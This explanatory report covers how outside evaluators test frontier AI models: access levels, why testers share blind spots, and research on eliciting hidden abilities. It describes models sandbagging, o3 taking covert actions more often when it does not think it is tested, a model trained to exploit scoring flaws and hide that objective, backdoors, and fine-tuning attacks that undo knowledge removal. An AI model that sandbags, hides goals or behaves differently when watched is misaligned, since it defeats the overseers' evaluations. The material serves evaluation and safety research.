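# Varying access and methods among outside evaluators of AI models

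## What access do outside testers get, and why might they miss the same things?

In an outside evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests an AI model or the developer's claims about its safety. Much of this testing happens shortly before a model's release. It usually aims to find out whether the model could help people do great harm, or could do harm of its own accord. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large AI companies, lists the dangers they typically test for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and AI research that runs without people. Some companies also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

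Developers run such tests themselves and then invite outsiders to test the model again. Several outsiders will probably find more problems than one would, since one may notice what another overlooks. How many more they find depends largely on whether they all test the model in the same way, with the same access, for the same few days.

### Who the testers are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can finish on their own. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models know about biology, with tools such as its Virology Capabilities Test. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it summarises in *Scheming research*, covered deception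 and sabotage and compared the model with earlier ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do similar work. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year testing OpenAI's models on hacking, chemistry and biology, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Access depends on the developer's consent. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), found no common rules for how evaluators and AI companies work together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told its reporter that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Governments can lose access too. In September 2026 Kelly, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), reported that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. A month later The Indian Express,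 in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reported a British minister's statement that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Most outside assessment involves no contract with the developer. It relies mainly on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

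### What a tester may get to handle

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so whoever copies them has the model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, for example, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter that model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and testers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send it text and receive its replies. A biology tester can write a script that sends three hundred questions through the API in one night and stores the answers.

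Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model gets an easy chemistry question wrong, a tester who can read its chain of thought may find a line about the advantages of a low score. That would suggest sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. OpenAI gave several outside testers direct access to chains of thought partly so that they could catch this, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

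OpenAI gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for release, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI let a panel of biology experts use a helpful-only model, which answers any request, even a harmful one, so that they could work through their own dangerous scenarios without refusals.

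Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data, which changes the model's weights. A tester might train a model on a few hundred solved hacking exercises and then measure how much better it hacks. Fine-tuning is one method of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers can also supply tools and allow more attempts. For example, a model may fail a programming problem on one attempt but solve it when given a tool for running code and ten attempts. The rest of this report largely concerns which testers can fine-tune.

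### From black box to white box

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what developers give testers into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Testers' access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Even a tester who has the helpful-only version, several checkpoints, the full chain of thought and the safety filters switched off has black-box access, because they still work only with text inputs and outputs.

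Grey-box access also gives the tester some information from inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a tester who samples a hundred answers will almost certainly miss it, while one who can read the probabilities can estimate how rare it is. This is also the first level of access at which testers can fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds full use of the activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a prompt) and the gradients (which show how a change to each weight would change the result). It also lets testers fine-tune the model with a training objective they design themselves.

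Information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. Developers can share very little of this. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At most, a developer would hand over full reports and transcripts. Time is how long the tester has, often days rather than weeks.

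These three can partly make up for each other. Log-probabilities let a tester reach a firm estimate from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues do not think that one can replace another. A planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who can read the entire training set.

They combine the three into Access Levels and match each level to a standard in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

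| Access Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | API, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Minimal: topics in the training data, system prompt, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| 2 | Level 1 plus fine-tuning on own data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Substantial: tool settings, detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
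| 3 | Level 2 plus activations, gradients, own training objective, the filters themselves | Comprehensive: make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Under the Code, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" methods may each count as appropriate. Best practice is what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The state of the art goes beyond that to the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go further still. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris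 Yotam's wiki.

The match between levels and standards is the researchers' own reading. Part of it goes like this: signatories must give those who monitor a model after release the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. Handing the same things to testers before release carries about the same risk, so testers should probably get them too, and both therefore belong in Level 1. Charnock and colleagues concede that the Code allows other readings, and that a company could follow best practice and still fall short of it. (Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels. It grades how much confidence an audit deserves, and its numbers do not line up with the Access Levels.)

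### Has an outsider had white-box access to a closed model?

Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box methods on closed models. The evidence that these methods uncover more came from models with public weights. The paper relied on published information, so it could have missed a private trial.

Fine-tuning access was somewhat less rare, since OpenAI had allowed it in at least one earlier case. With gpt-oss, however, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker could make of it, and asked outsiders to review the method and results. OpenAI said that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such work. The reviewers did change the final procedure, but they were reviewing OpenAI's experiment rather than running their own.

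Outside testers' access had changed little by spring 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and a good deal of confidential information. This was generous, but the model access was still black-box. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, still had to call for access to fine-tuning and activations. Its main evidence was Anthropic's work on its own model, Mythos Preview. Signs that the model thought it was being tested appeared at a rate of 6.5% in its activations and 0.8% in its chain of thought. An outside tester reading only the chain of thought would have seen the lower rate. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, developers withhold access to model internals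 because they fear exposing trade secrets.

That last claim now looks too strong, though so far only because of an agreement, not a result. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is the closest thing so far to an outside white-box pilot, although the findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

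### An ability that no prompt brings out

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model, M, on a huge amount of text that includes thousands of manuals and fault reports for one make of pump controller, the small computer that opens and shuts valves in a waterworks. M has learned enough from them to write a program that takes over such a controller, but nobody at the company knows this. M never combines what it knows into a working attack, because nothing in its later training rewarded that sort of answer. It always starts with a standard attack that works on other machines but fails on this one. Refusals don't cause this failure, so the helpful-only version fails in the same way.

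Now someone fine-tunes M on two hundred solved exercises that use a toy controller and never mention the real one. After a few hours of training, M takes a different first step and succeeds in 31 of 50 attempts, up from none.

Before release, four skilled testers get access to M for a week through the same API, with the filters off and the chain of thought visible. The first asks M four hundred questions about industrial control systems and has experts mark the answers. The second builds a working copy of a pump controller, gives M tools for writing and running code, and lets it try to take over the controller two hundred times. The third hires two engineers who break into such systems for a living, and they spend three days trying to coax a successful attack out of M. The fourth suspects sandbagging, reads M's reasoning line by line, and finds a genuine attempt that goes wrong at the first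 step. All four accurately report that they found no evidence that M can take over a pump controller.

Someone who reads all four will feel a good deal safer than after reading one. But the testers would have written the same four reports about a model that had never seen a pump manual. On the question of whether M has the ability, the reports therefore carry no information, and a fifth or a tenth from the same API would add none. This is a shared miss: a danger that no tester with a given kind of access and method can find, however many of them look. (The next step, how much a tester adds when errors are only partly shared, needs some probability.)

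If the public can only ever reach M through an API, an ability that prompts cannot bring out may never hurt anyone. The reports are decent evidence that a stranger with API access and a week to spare will not get the program out of M. This evidence stops being reassuring if the weights leak or the company sells fine-tuning to its customers. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify. Better prompting methods or the company's next round of training might also bring the ability out.

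### Four careful testers and four careless ones

Four testers can also report "nothing found" for much more ordinary reasons. Suppose M will write the attack program for anyone who gives it a code tool and a dozen attempts. One tester forgets to switch the filters off, another gives up after three attempts, a third marks correct answers as wrong, and the fourth loses two days to a server fault and never runs the hard questions. Because these causes are unrelated, a fifth tester would quite likely have found the program, as would the same four with another week. Anyone who read their logs would see what went wrong, whereas the careful testers' logs are in order.

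CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that an attacker could do nothing with them. After further analysis, the team combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped earlier, it would have reported much less, even with the same access.

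Testers with only a week tend to fall back on public benchmarks and shared collections of prompts, according to Charnock and colleagues, so limited time can lead them to use similar methods. The model itself can also cause testers to miss the same things. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If a model behaves better whenever a situation looks like a test, all testers whose evaluations are recognizable as tests will get the same overly favorable result. Testers with only ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because that access does not let them edit a model's reasoning.

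Recruiting more testers of the same kind helps against carelessness and does little against a shared miss. Five proposals aim at making the testers differ:

1. Developers could give some testers fine-tuning or the weights themselves, so that at least one of them can reach abilities like M's.
2. They could give some testers much longer than others, enough to build new tests instead of running the ones everybody has.
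3. Whoever coordinates the testing could assign each tester a different method, so that two of them do not spend the same week on the same prompts.
4. Developers could rotate their red teams, the people who attack a model with permission in order to find its weaknesses, so that fresh people replace those whose habits have settled.
5. Companies, governments or charities could pay for independent research on elicitation, so that testers have better methods to draw on than the ones they all share today.

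## How much does another tester add when errors are correlated?

Real testers of a model like M presumably fall between the four careful ones, who all missed the same thing, and the four careless ones, whose misses were unrelated. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how much an extra tester adds in that range, but the calculation depends on what the testers produce. Some estimate a quantity, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can finish, while others look for a particular danger and report whether they found it.

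### Testers who estimate a number

Suppose several testers each estimate how often M succeeds at some kind of hacking task. Part of each estimate's error is specific to the tester and comes from the tasks they happened to pick or from luck in the runs. The rest is shared by the whole group. For example, if they all give M the same poor tools, their estimates will all be too low.

The variance, σ², measures how large the errors usually are (it is the average of the squared error). The correlation, ρ, is the fraction of this variance that comes from the common part. At 0 the testers' errors have nothing to do with one another, and at 1 they all make exactly the same error. To keep things simple, assume that all the testers are equally accurate and that any two of them are equally correlated. Averaging n estimates then shrinks the testers' own errors and leaves the common one alone, so the variance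 of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The average of m estimates with unrelated errors has variance σ²/m. Equating the two expressions and solving for m gives the effective number of testers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.6, two testers are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, four to 1.43, and ten to only 1.56. However many testers are added, the equivalent number stays below 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here. At ρ = 0.2, four testers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and the limit is 5.

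If a single tester is typically off by ten percentage points, the average of four independent testers is off by about five. If the testers' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the average of four is off by 8.4 points, and the average of a thousand by 7.7.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for information sources of any kind, mostly with normally distributed errors. They found that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on that number tend to be "remarkably low". According to *Why Are Experts Correlated*, they did this much as above, by asking how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker as uncertain as the correlated ones do. The same article concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile.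 It also notes that experts agree with one another far more in some fields than in others, so a value of ρ for biology testers might not apply to hacking testers.

The ceiling only holds for more testers of the same kind. Take the four at ρ = 0.6 and add a fifth like them, and the effective number goes from 1.43 to 1.47. A fifth who is just as accurate but whose errors are unrelated to the others' takes it to 2.43. Even if this fifth tester's typical error is twice as large, the total comes to 1.68, slightly more than any number of the original kind could reach. (Whoever combines the estimates has to give the rough one less weight.)

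It is harder to say what makes a tester's errors unrelated to the others'. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared asking more experts with having one expert use more than one method, as ways of improving people's estimates of correlations. Both helped, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more. This is some evidence against the idea that method matters most. A person who switches methods may keep the same mistaken beliefs. But those experts were all making judgements, and no method let one of them see something hidden from the rest, as fine-tuning might with M.

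### Testers who look for a danger

When testers are looking for a danger, only one of them needs to find it, so the relevant figure is the chance that all of them miss it rather than the average of their estimates. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose some models have a dangerous ability, and in 30% of them every tester working through the API misses it. In the other 70%, each API tester misses it with probability 1/7, independently of the others. Suppose also that testers never raise false alarms.

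One tester then misses 30% of dangers plus a seventh of the other 70%, or 40% in total. Two testers both miss 31.4%, four all miss 30.03%, and a hundred would still all miss 30%. Someone who knew only that each tester misses 40% of dangers, and who assumed the testers were independent, would calculate that all four miss 2.6% (0.4⁴), about a twelfth of the true figure.

If one of the four testers can fine-tune the model, and this deeper access lets them find 60% of the shared misses, the four together miss only 40% of the 30%, or 12% of dangers. This assumes the tester does as well as the others on everything else.

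We can compare these results by their weight of evidence, measured in bits. The weight of a result is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely it is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, so each bit in favour of safety doubles the odds that the model is safe. Here a safe model always gets an all-clear, while a dangerous one gets it only when every tester misses the danger. The weight of an all-clear is therefore log₂(1/miss rate), where the miss rate is the chance that every tester misses. One tester's all-clear provides log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits.

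The chance that a cleared model is dangerous also depends on how likely it was to be dangerous before testing. If 200 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, one API tester clears the 800 safe models and 80 of the dangerous ones, so 80 of the 880 cleared models, or 9.1%, are dangerous. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other groups.

| Who tests | Chance that all miss | Weight of an all-clear | Chance of danger after it, starting from 20% |
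|---|---|---|---|
| One API tester | 40% | 1.32 bits | 9.1% |
| Four API testers | 30% | 1.74 bits | 7.0% |
| One API tester and one with deeper access | 13% | 2.90 bits | 3.2% |
| Three API testers and one with deeper access | 12% | 3.06 bits | 2.9% |
| Four testers with the same 40% miss rate, if they were independent | 2.6% | 5.29 bits | 0.6% |

Three extra API testers together add 0.42 bits, about a third of what the first one added. Measured in bits, the four are worth 1.31 independent testers. Swapping one of them for a tester with deeper access adds another 1.32 bits. Working alone, the tester with deeper access misses 22% of dangers, which is fewer than any number of API testers would miss together. That last comparison depends heavily on the assumption that this tester is as good as anyone at the ordinary work, which a specialist in fine-tuning might not be.

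Leaving out false alarms understates the value of testers of the same kind. Testers sometimes report a danger that isn't there. A second tester with the same access can check the report by trying to reproduce it, and using the same methods helps.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The shared misses in this example are an assumption. People in software engineering had long hoped that separate teams would make independent mistakes, and an experiment in the 1980s tested this.

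In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The hope was that the versions would fail independently, in which case a majority vote among three mediocre programs could produce a very reliable system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people have started trying it again now that language models write code cheaply.

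Knight and Leveson (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They forbade the students to discuss the work with one another and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the output with that of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

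Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 of the million cases, and version 20, written in California, failed on all 323 of them. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one shared failure would be expected.

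Some of the shared faults had recognisable causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The experimenters thought the specification was clear on these points. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

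About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer two explanations but could not decide between them. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Or people may also make many unique mistakes, but compilers and testing catch those and leave the common ones. If the second explanation holds for AI testing, good quality control, such as rerunning crashed jobs and checking the grading, would remove the kind of error that a second tester would have caught.

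Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with under a year's work experience, and they said the result might not extend to others. They also said it shows only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

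### Why separate work still produces common errors

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had a mathematical explanation in 1985, and Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives a plain account of it. Some inputs are harder than others. An aircraft's control program has an easy job in level flight and a hard one when landing in violent wind. For each input, call the share of all possible programs that would fail on it the input's difficulty. Two programs written separately can fail independently on any given input and still fail together too often overall, since one program's failure is a sign that the input was hard. The chance that both fail is

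(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is never realistic, so separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Detection works the same way, with dangers in place of inputs. For an API tester, 30% of dangers have difficulty 1 and the rest have difficulty 1/7. The average is 0.4 and the variance 0.154, so two testers both miss with probability 0.16 + 0.154, or 31.4%, as before. Littlewood gives an extreme example with two cooling pumps. If conditions one time in ten make every pump of that type fail, and every pump works otherwise, then two pumps fail exactly as often as one, because every failure is shared.

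Things change if the two programs come from different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each method have its own difficulties. A team might have to use a different programming language, say, and would then find different inputs hard. The chance that both fail becomes

(average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance

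The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than two independent programs would, though Littlewood thought this unlikely in practice for programs.

Comparing a few possible partners for one API tester shows which qualities score well under the formula. The specialist in this comparison examines the model's internals, finds 60% of the shared misses, and is poor at finding anything else.

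| Partner | Misses alone | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another API tester | 40% | 31% |
| A tester with deeper access who is equally good at ordinary dangers | 22% | 13% |
| A specialist who misses 70% of ordinary dangers | 61% | 19% |
| Someone who misses 95% of everything | 95% | 38% |

The specialist is much worse alone than another API tester but a far better choice as the second tester. The covariance is negative, so the pair's joint miss rate is 19%, below the 24% that independent errors would give. Being different is not enough, though. The person in the bottom row misses everything at the same rate, so their errors are uncorrelated with the API tester's, but adding them improves the result by only two points.

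### Two ways of checking a railway program

Some data exist on finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what AI testers do. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained students either to read through code or to test it by running it, gave them two programs with eight planted faults each, and counted how many people missed each fault. After exclusions, the data covered 27 code readers and 36 testers.

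The two groups had trouble with different faults. Among the testers, 94% missed the same fault, which only 15% of the checkers missed. Another fault was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. On average, checkers missed 43% of faults and testers missed 48%, so checking worked somewhat better.

From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that different pairs of people would miss, pooling the two programs. Two checkers would miss 24.4%, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The mixed pair's figure is below the 20.6% expected if checkers' and testers' misses were independent, but this gain came from only one of the programs. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, and a mixed pair would miss slightly more than independence predicts (19.9% against 19.4%), though still less than two checkers or two testers.

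A mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two unmixed pairs. This is because the squared difference between the two methods' difficulties for each fault, averaged over all faults, can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives the result. If the unmixed pairs are equally good, mixing beats both unless each fault is equally hard for both methods. Littlewood and colleagues suggest deliberately making the unmixed pairs equally good, for example by giving the weaker method more time until the two are level. Under similar conditions, it is best to divide any number of checks among several methods as evenly as possible.

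In principle, using a much stronger method twice can catch more faults than pairing it with a weaker one. Code checkers were bad at finding one class of faults, involving the labels for train routes, which testers found easily. For a hypothetical program in which half the faults are of this class, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two testers would miss 19.2% of faults and a tester paired with a code checker would miss 19.4%. The gap is small, and they point out that the calculation favors using one method twice because it treats all the faults in a class as equally hard. For the two real programs, it understated what two testers would miss by six percentage points. The data contain no case where using one method twice did better.

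Faults differ greatly in how much harm they do, and a method may find many small ones and few large ones. The main job of outside testers of AI models is to find a handful of very serious dangers, so the total number of findings could be a poor guide to how much another tester adds.

### Numbers that nobody has

Nobody seems to have measured a shared miss rate or a ρ for testers of AI models, and doing so would be hard. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs, a million test cases and a reference program to check the answers against. A developer has perhaps half a dozen outside testers and no reference for what its model can do. If all the testers miss a danger, it won't appear in their reports. Comparing the testers' findings helps a little, but only with dangers that at least one of them found.

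These models were hard to apply even to software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the difficulty model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are so hard to estimate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

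The value of deeper access depends on the size of the shared miss. If the shared miss is 5% instead of 30%, deeper access for one of four testers still adds about 1.3 bits, but the chance that a cleared model is dangerous falls only from 1.2% to 0.5%, compared with 7.0% to 2.9% in the original case. A developer worried about theft of its weights might reasonably accept the security risk if the shared miss is 30% and refuse it if the shared miss is 5%, but at present it can't tell which case it is in.

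We would also learn little from a measured correlation alone. In the original case, the correlation between two API testers' misses is about 0.64. If both become much more careful and miss only one in a hundred of the dangers within their reach, the correlation rises to about 0.97. Each is now a better tester, even though nearly everything they still miss is missed by both. Hiring careless testers could lower the correlation. A common funder or a shared set of tools, by contrast, could raise it by making testers look for and overlook the same things.

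Some of the improvements from the five proposals would therefore help very little in this kind of case. If longer windows or fresh staff stopped the four API testers from ever missing anything within their reach, their joint miss rate would fall only from 30.03% to 30%. Halving the shared miss, say with a better way of eliciting what a model can do, would lower it to 15%. The main question for each proposal is whether it reduces the shared miss or only each tester's own misses.

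## What do testers find with weights or fine-tuning that API testers miss?

Deeper access can mean reading a model's internals without changing it, or training the model further. A developer can allow one without the other. People argued for giving outsiders both before most of the experiments were run. Charnock and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that deeper access could uncover dangers that black-box testing misses.

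### Reading the internals

A language model passes each prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the activations it receives into new ones. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a probability for each possible next word. A tester with white-box access can do this conversion after an earlier layer and see which words get the highest probabilities at that point. Researchers call this the logit lens.

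*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model built to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When the word was "smile", an API tester would have seen only the hints. The logit lens gave "smile" a high probability at about layers 30 to 37, so a tester with the weights could have read the word at layer 32.

The experiments repeatedly use two other tools, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. To make one for deception, a tester records the activations while the model plays an honest character and then a dishonest one, and finds the direction that best separates the two sets. During a real test, the tester measures how far the activations lie in that direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, each of which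 tends to respond to one theme, such as programming errors or government regulation. The tester reads short descriptions of the active features and looks for any that don't belong.

All of these tools work only if the model uses the information during the run the tester examines. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared them with other attacks on models that keep secrets. Reading the internals always beat a plain question-and-answer baseline, but other attacks did better when the tester asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret at any layer, so only some runs contain a trace of it. The researchers also found that training had biased one word-game model's activations towards its secret, which made reading the activations look more effective than it would normally be.

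Reading the model's internals would help even less with M, the model that could take over a pump controller but never did. A sparse autoencoder might show that M connects a prompt with this make of controller, which would help a tester decide where to investigate. It wouldn't show that M can write a working attack, because M never gets as far as writing one.

### Changing the model

To look for a hidden ability, a tester can fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions, adjusting its weights to make those solutions more likely, and then test it on different tasks of the same kind. If its score jumps, the model probably already had most of the ability, because a few solutions contain far too little information to teach virology or hacking from scratch.

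This reasoning fails if the test tasks are too close to the training ones. In one experiment, a single example of a won or drawn game raised most models' tic-tac-toe scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied the same way, so the models only had to repeat the example's moves.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much more a tester finds by changing the model than by prompting it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They made 65 versions of it using eight methods for removing such knowledge. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They attacked every version in eleven ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that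 tampered with the activations or weights.

One of the most successful removal methods lowered the score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Two of the eight methods left the model barely able to write fluent text. For the other six, the best prompt attack recovered between 2% and 30% of the lost score, and the best tampering attack recovered between 70% and 102%.

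Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and it took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The recovered scores stopped at about the level of the original model, which fits the view that the models had kept the knowledge rather than learning it afresh from the biology papers used for training.

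Che and colleagues also compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack on each of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64. Compared with a private prompt attack from UK AISI, which the people running the fine-tuning had not seen, it did as well or better on 60 and worse on five.

The attacks' results overlapped a good deal. Che and colleagues compared which attacks succeeded on which models and found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation among all eleven attacks. The largest pattern appeared to separate the two strongest fine-tuning attacks from the others. A tester who has already tried five prompt attacks would therefore expect to learn more from a first fine-tuning attack than from a sixth prompt attack.

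For a closed model, the 66% is the right figure only if the weights leak or the developer sells fine-tuning. If the public can only send prompts, the 28% is right today and the 66% is an overestimate, perhaps a large one. Che and colleagues defend the overestimate by noting that engineers design buildings for several times the load they expect. They also tested whether tampering results help predict the worst that prompts can do. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to 0.83 with both kinds of attack. This modest improvement is probably the better guide to what fine-tuning adds for a model that stays behind an API.

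### Editing the activations while the model runs

Testers with access to a model's weights can also leave them unchanged and alter the activations during a run. The usual method, called steering, adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one layer. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using models in which they had hidden a known ability. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the ability, but steering could not. When the task was to write code, only fine-tuning worked, and the researchers recommended that method.

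A year later, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, overturned part of this verdict. They looked for the direction v along which a model's activations differ between honest runs and runs where it underperforms. (v has length 1.) Ordinary steering pushes the activations h some way along v. Le and colleagues instead remove whatever value h has along v and put in the value t from the honest runs:

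h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

The value was −28 when one model underperformed and 68 when it was honest. Setting it to 0, which is 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the hidden ability. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed flat until about 61% of the way and then rose steeply. Someone who raised it half as far as necessary would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

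The method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions in eleven models, about the same as fine-tuning, when the value was set correctly at a few well-chosen layers. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It was less effective on code. It worked on three models that specialise in programming, but it was unreliable on a general model and made that model's writing worse.

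A tester with full white-box access in 2025 would most likely have tried steering and reported a failure, and someone with the same access in 2026 might succeed. An all-clear from a well-equipped tester therefore depends on the state of the methods as well as on the access. (How independent research might improve methods is a separate proposal.)

Outside testers would also struggle to meet the method's main requirement, which is pairs of runs where the model does its best in one and not in the other. Le and colleagues had such pairs because they knew what the models were hiding. They need only two to five pairs, and think a few honest examples might be enough, but a tester facing an unfamiliar closed model has no sure way of knowing which runs are honest. The direction that worked for one kind of hiding also failed for others, and no fixed edit worked for one type of model.

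### Looking for a hidden objective

Testers also want to know what a model tends to do, not only what it can do. For instance, they want to know whether it pursues a goal it doesn't reveal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether human auditors could find such a goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

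That is encouraging for auditing in general. But the four teams had different members, so a single failure could come from weaker access, less skill or bad luck. The same teams can't repeat the audit because they now know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* got around this by replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and a further step combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to success.

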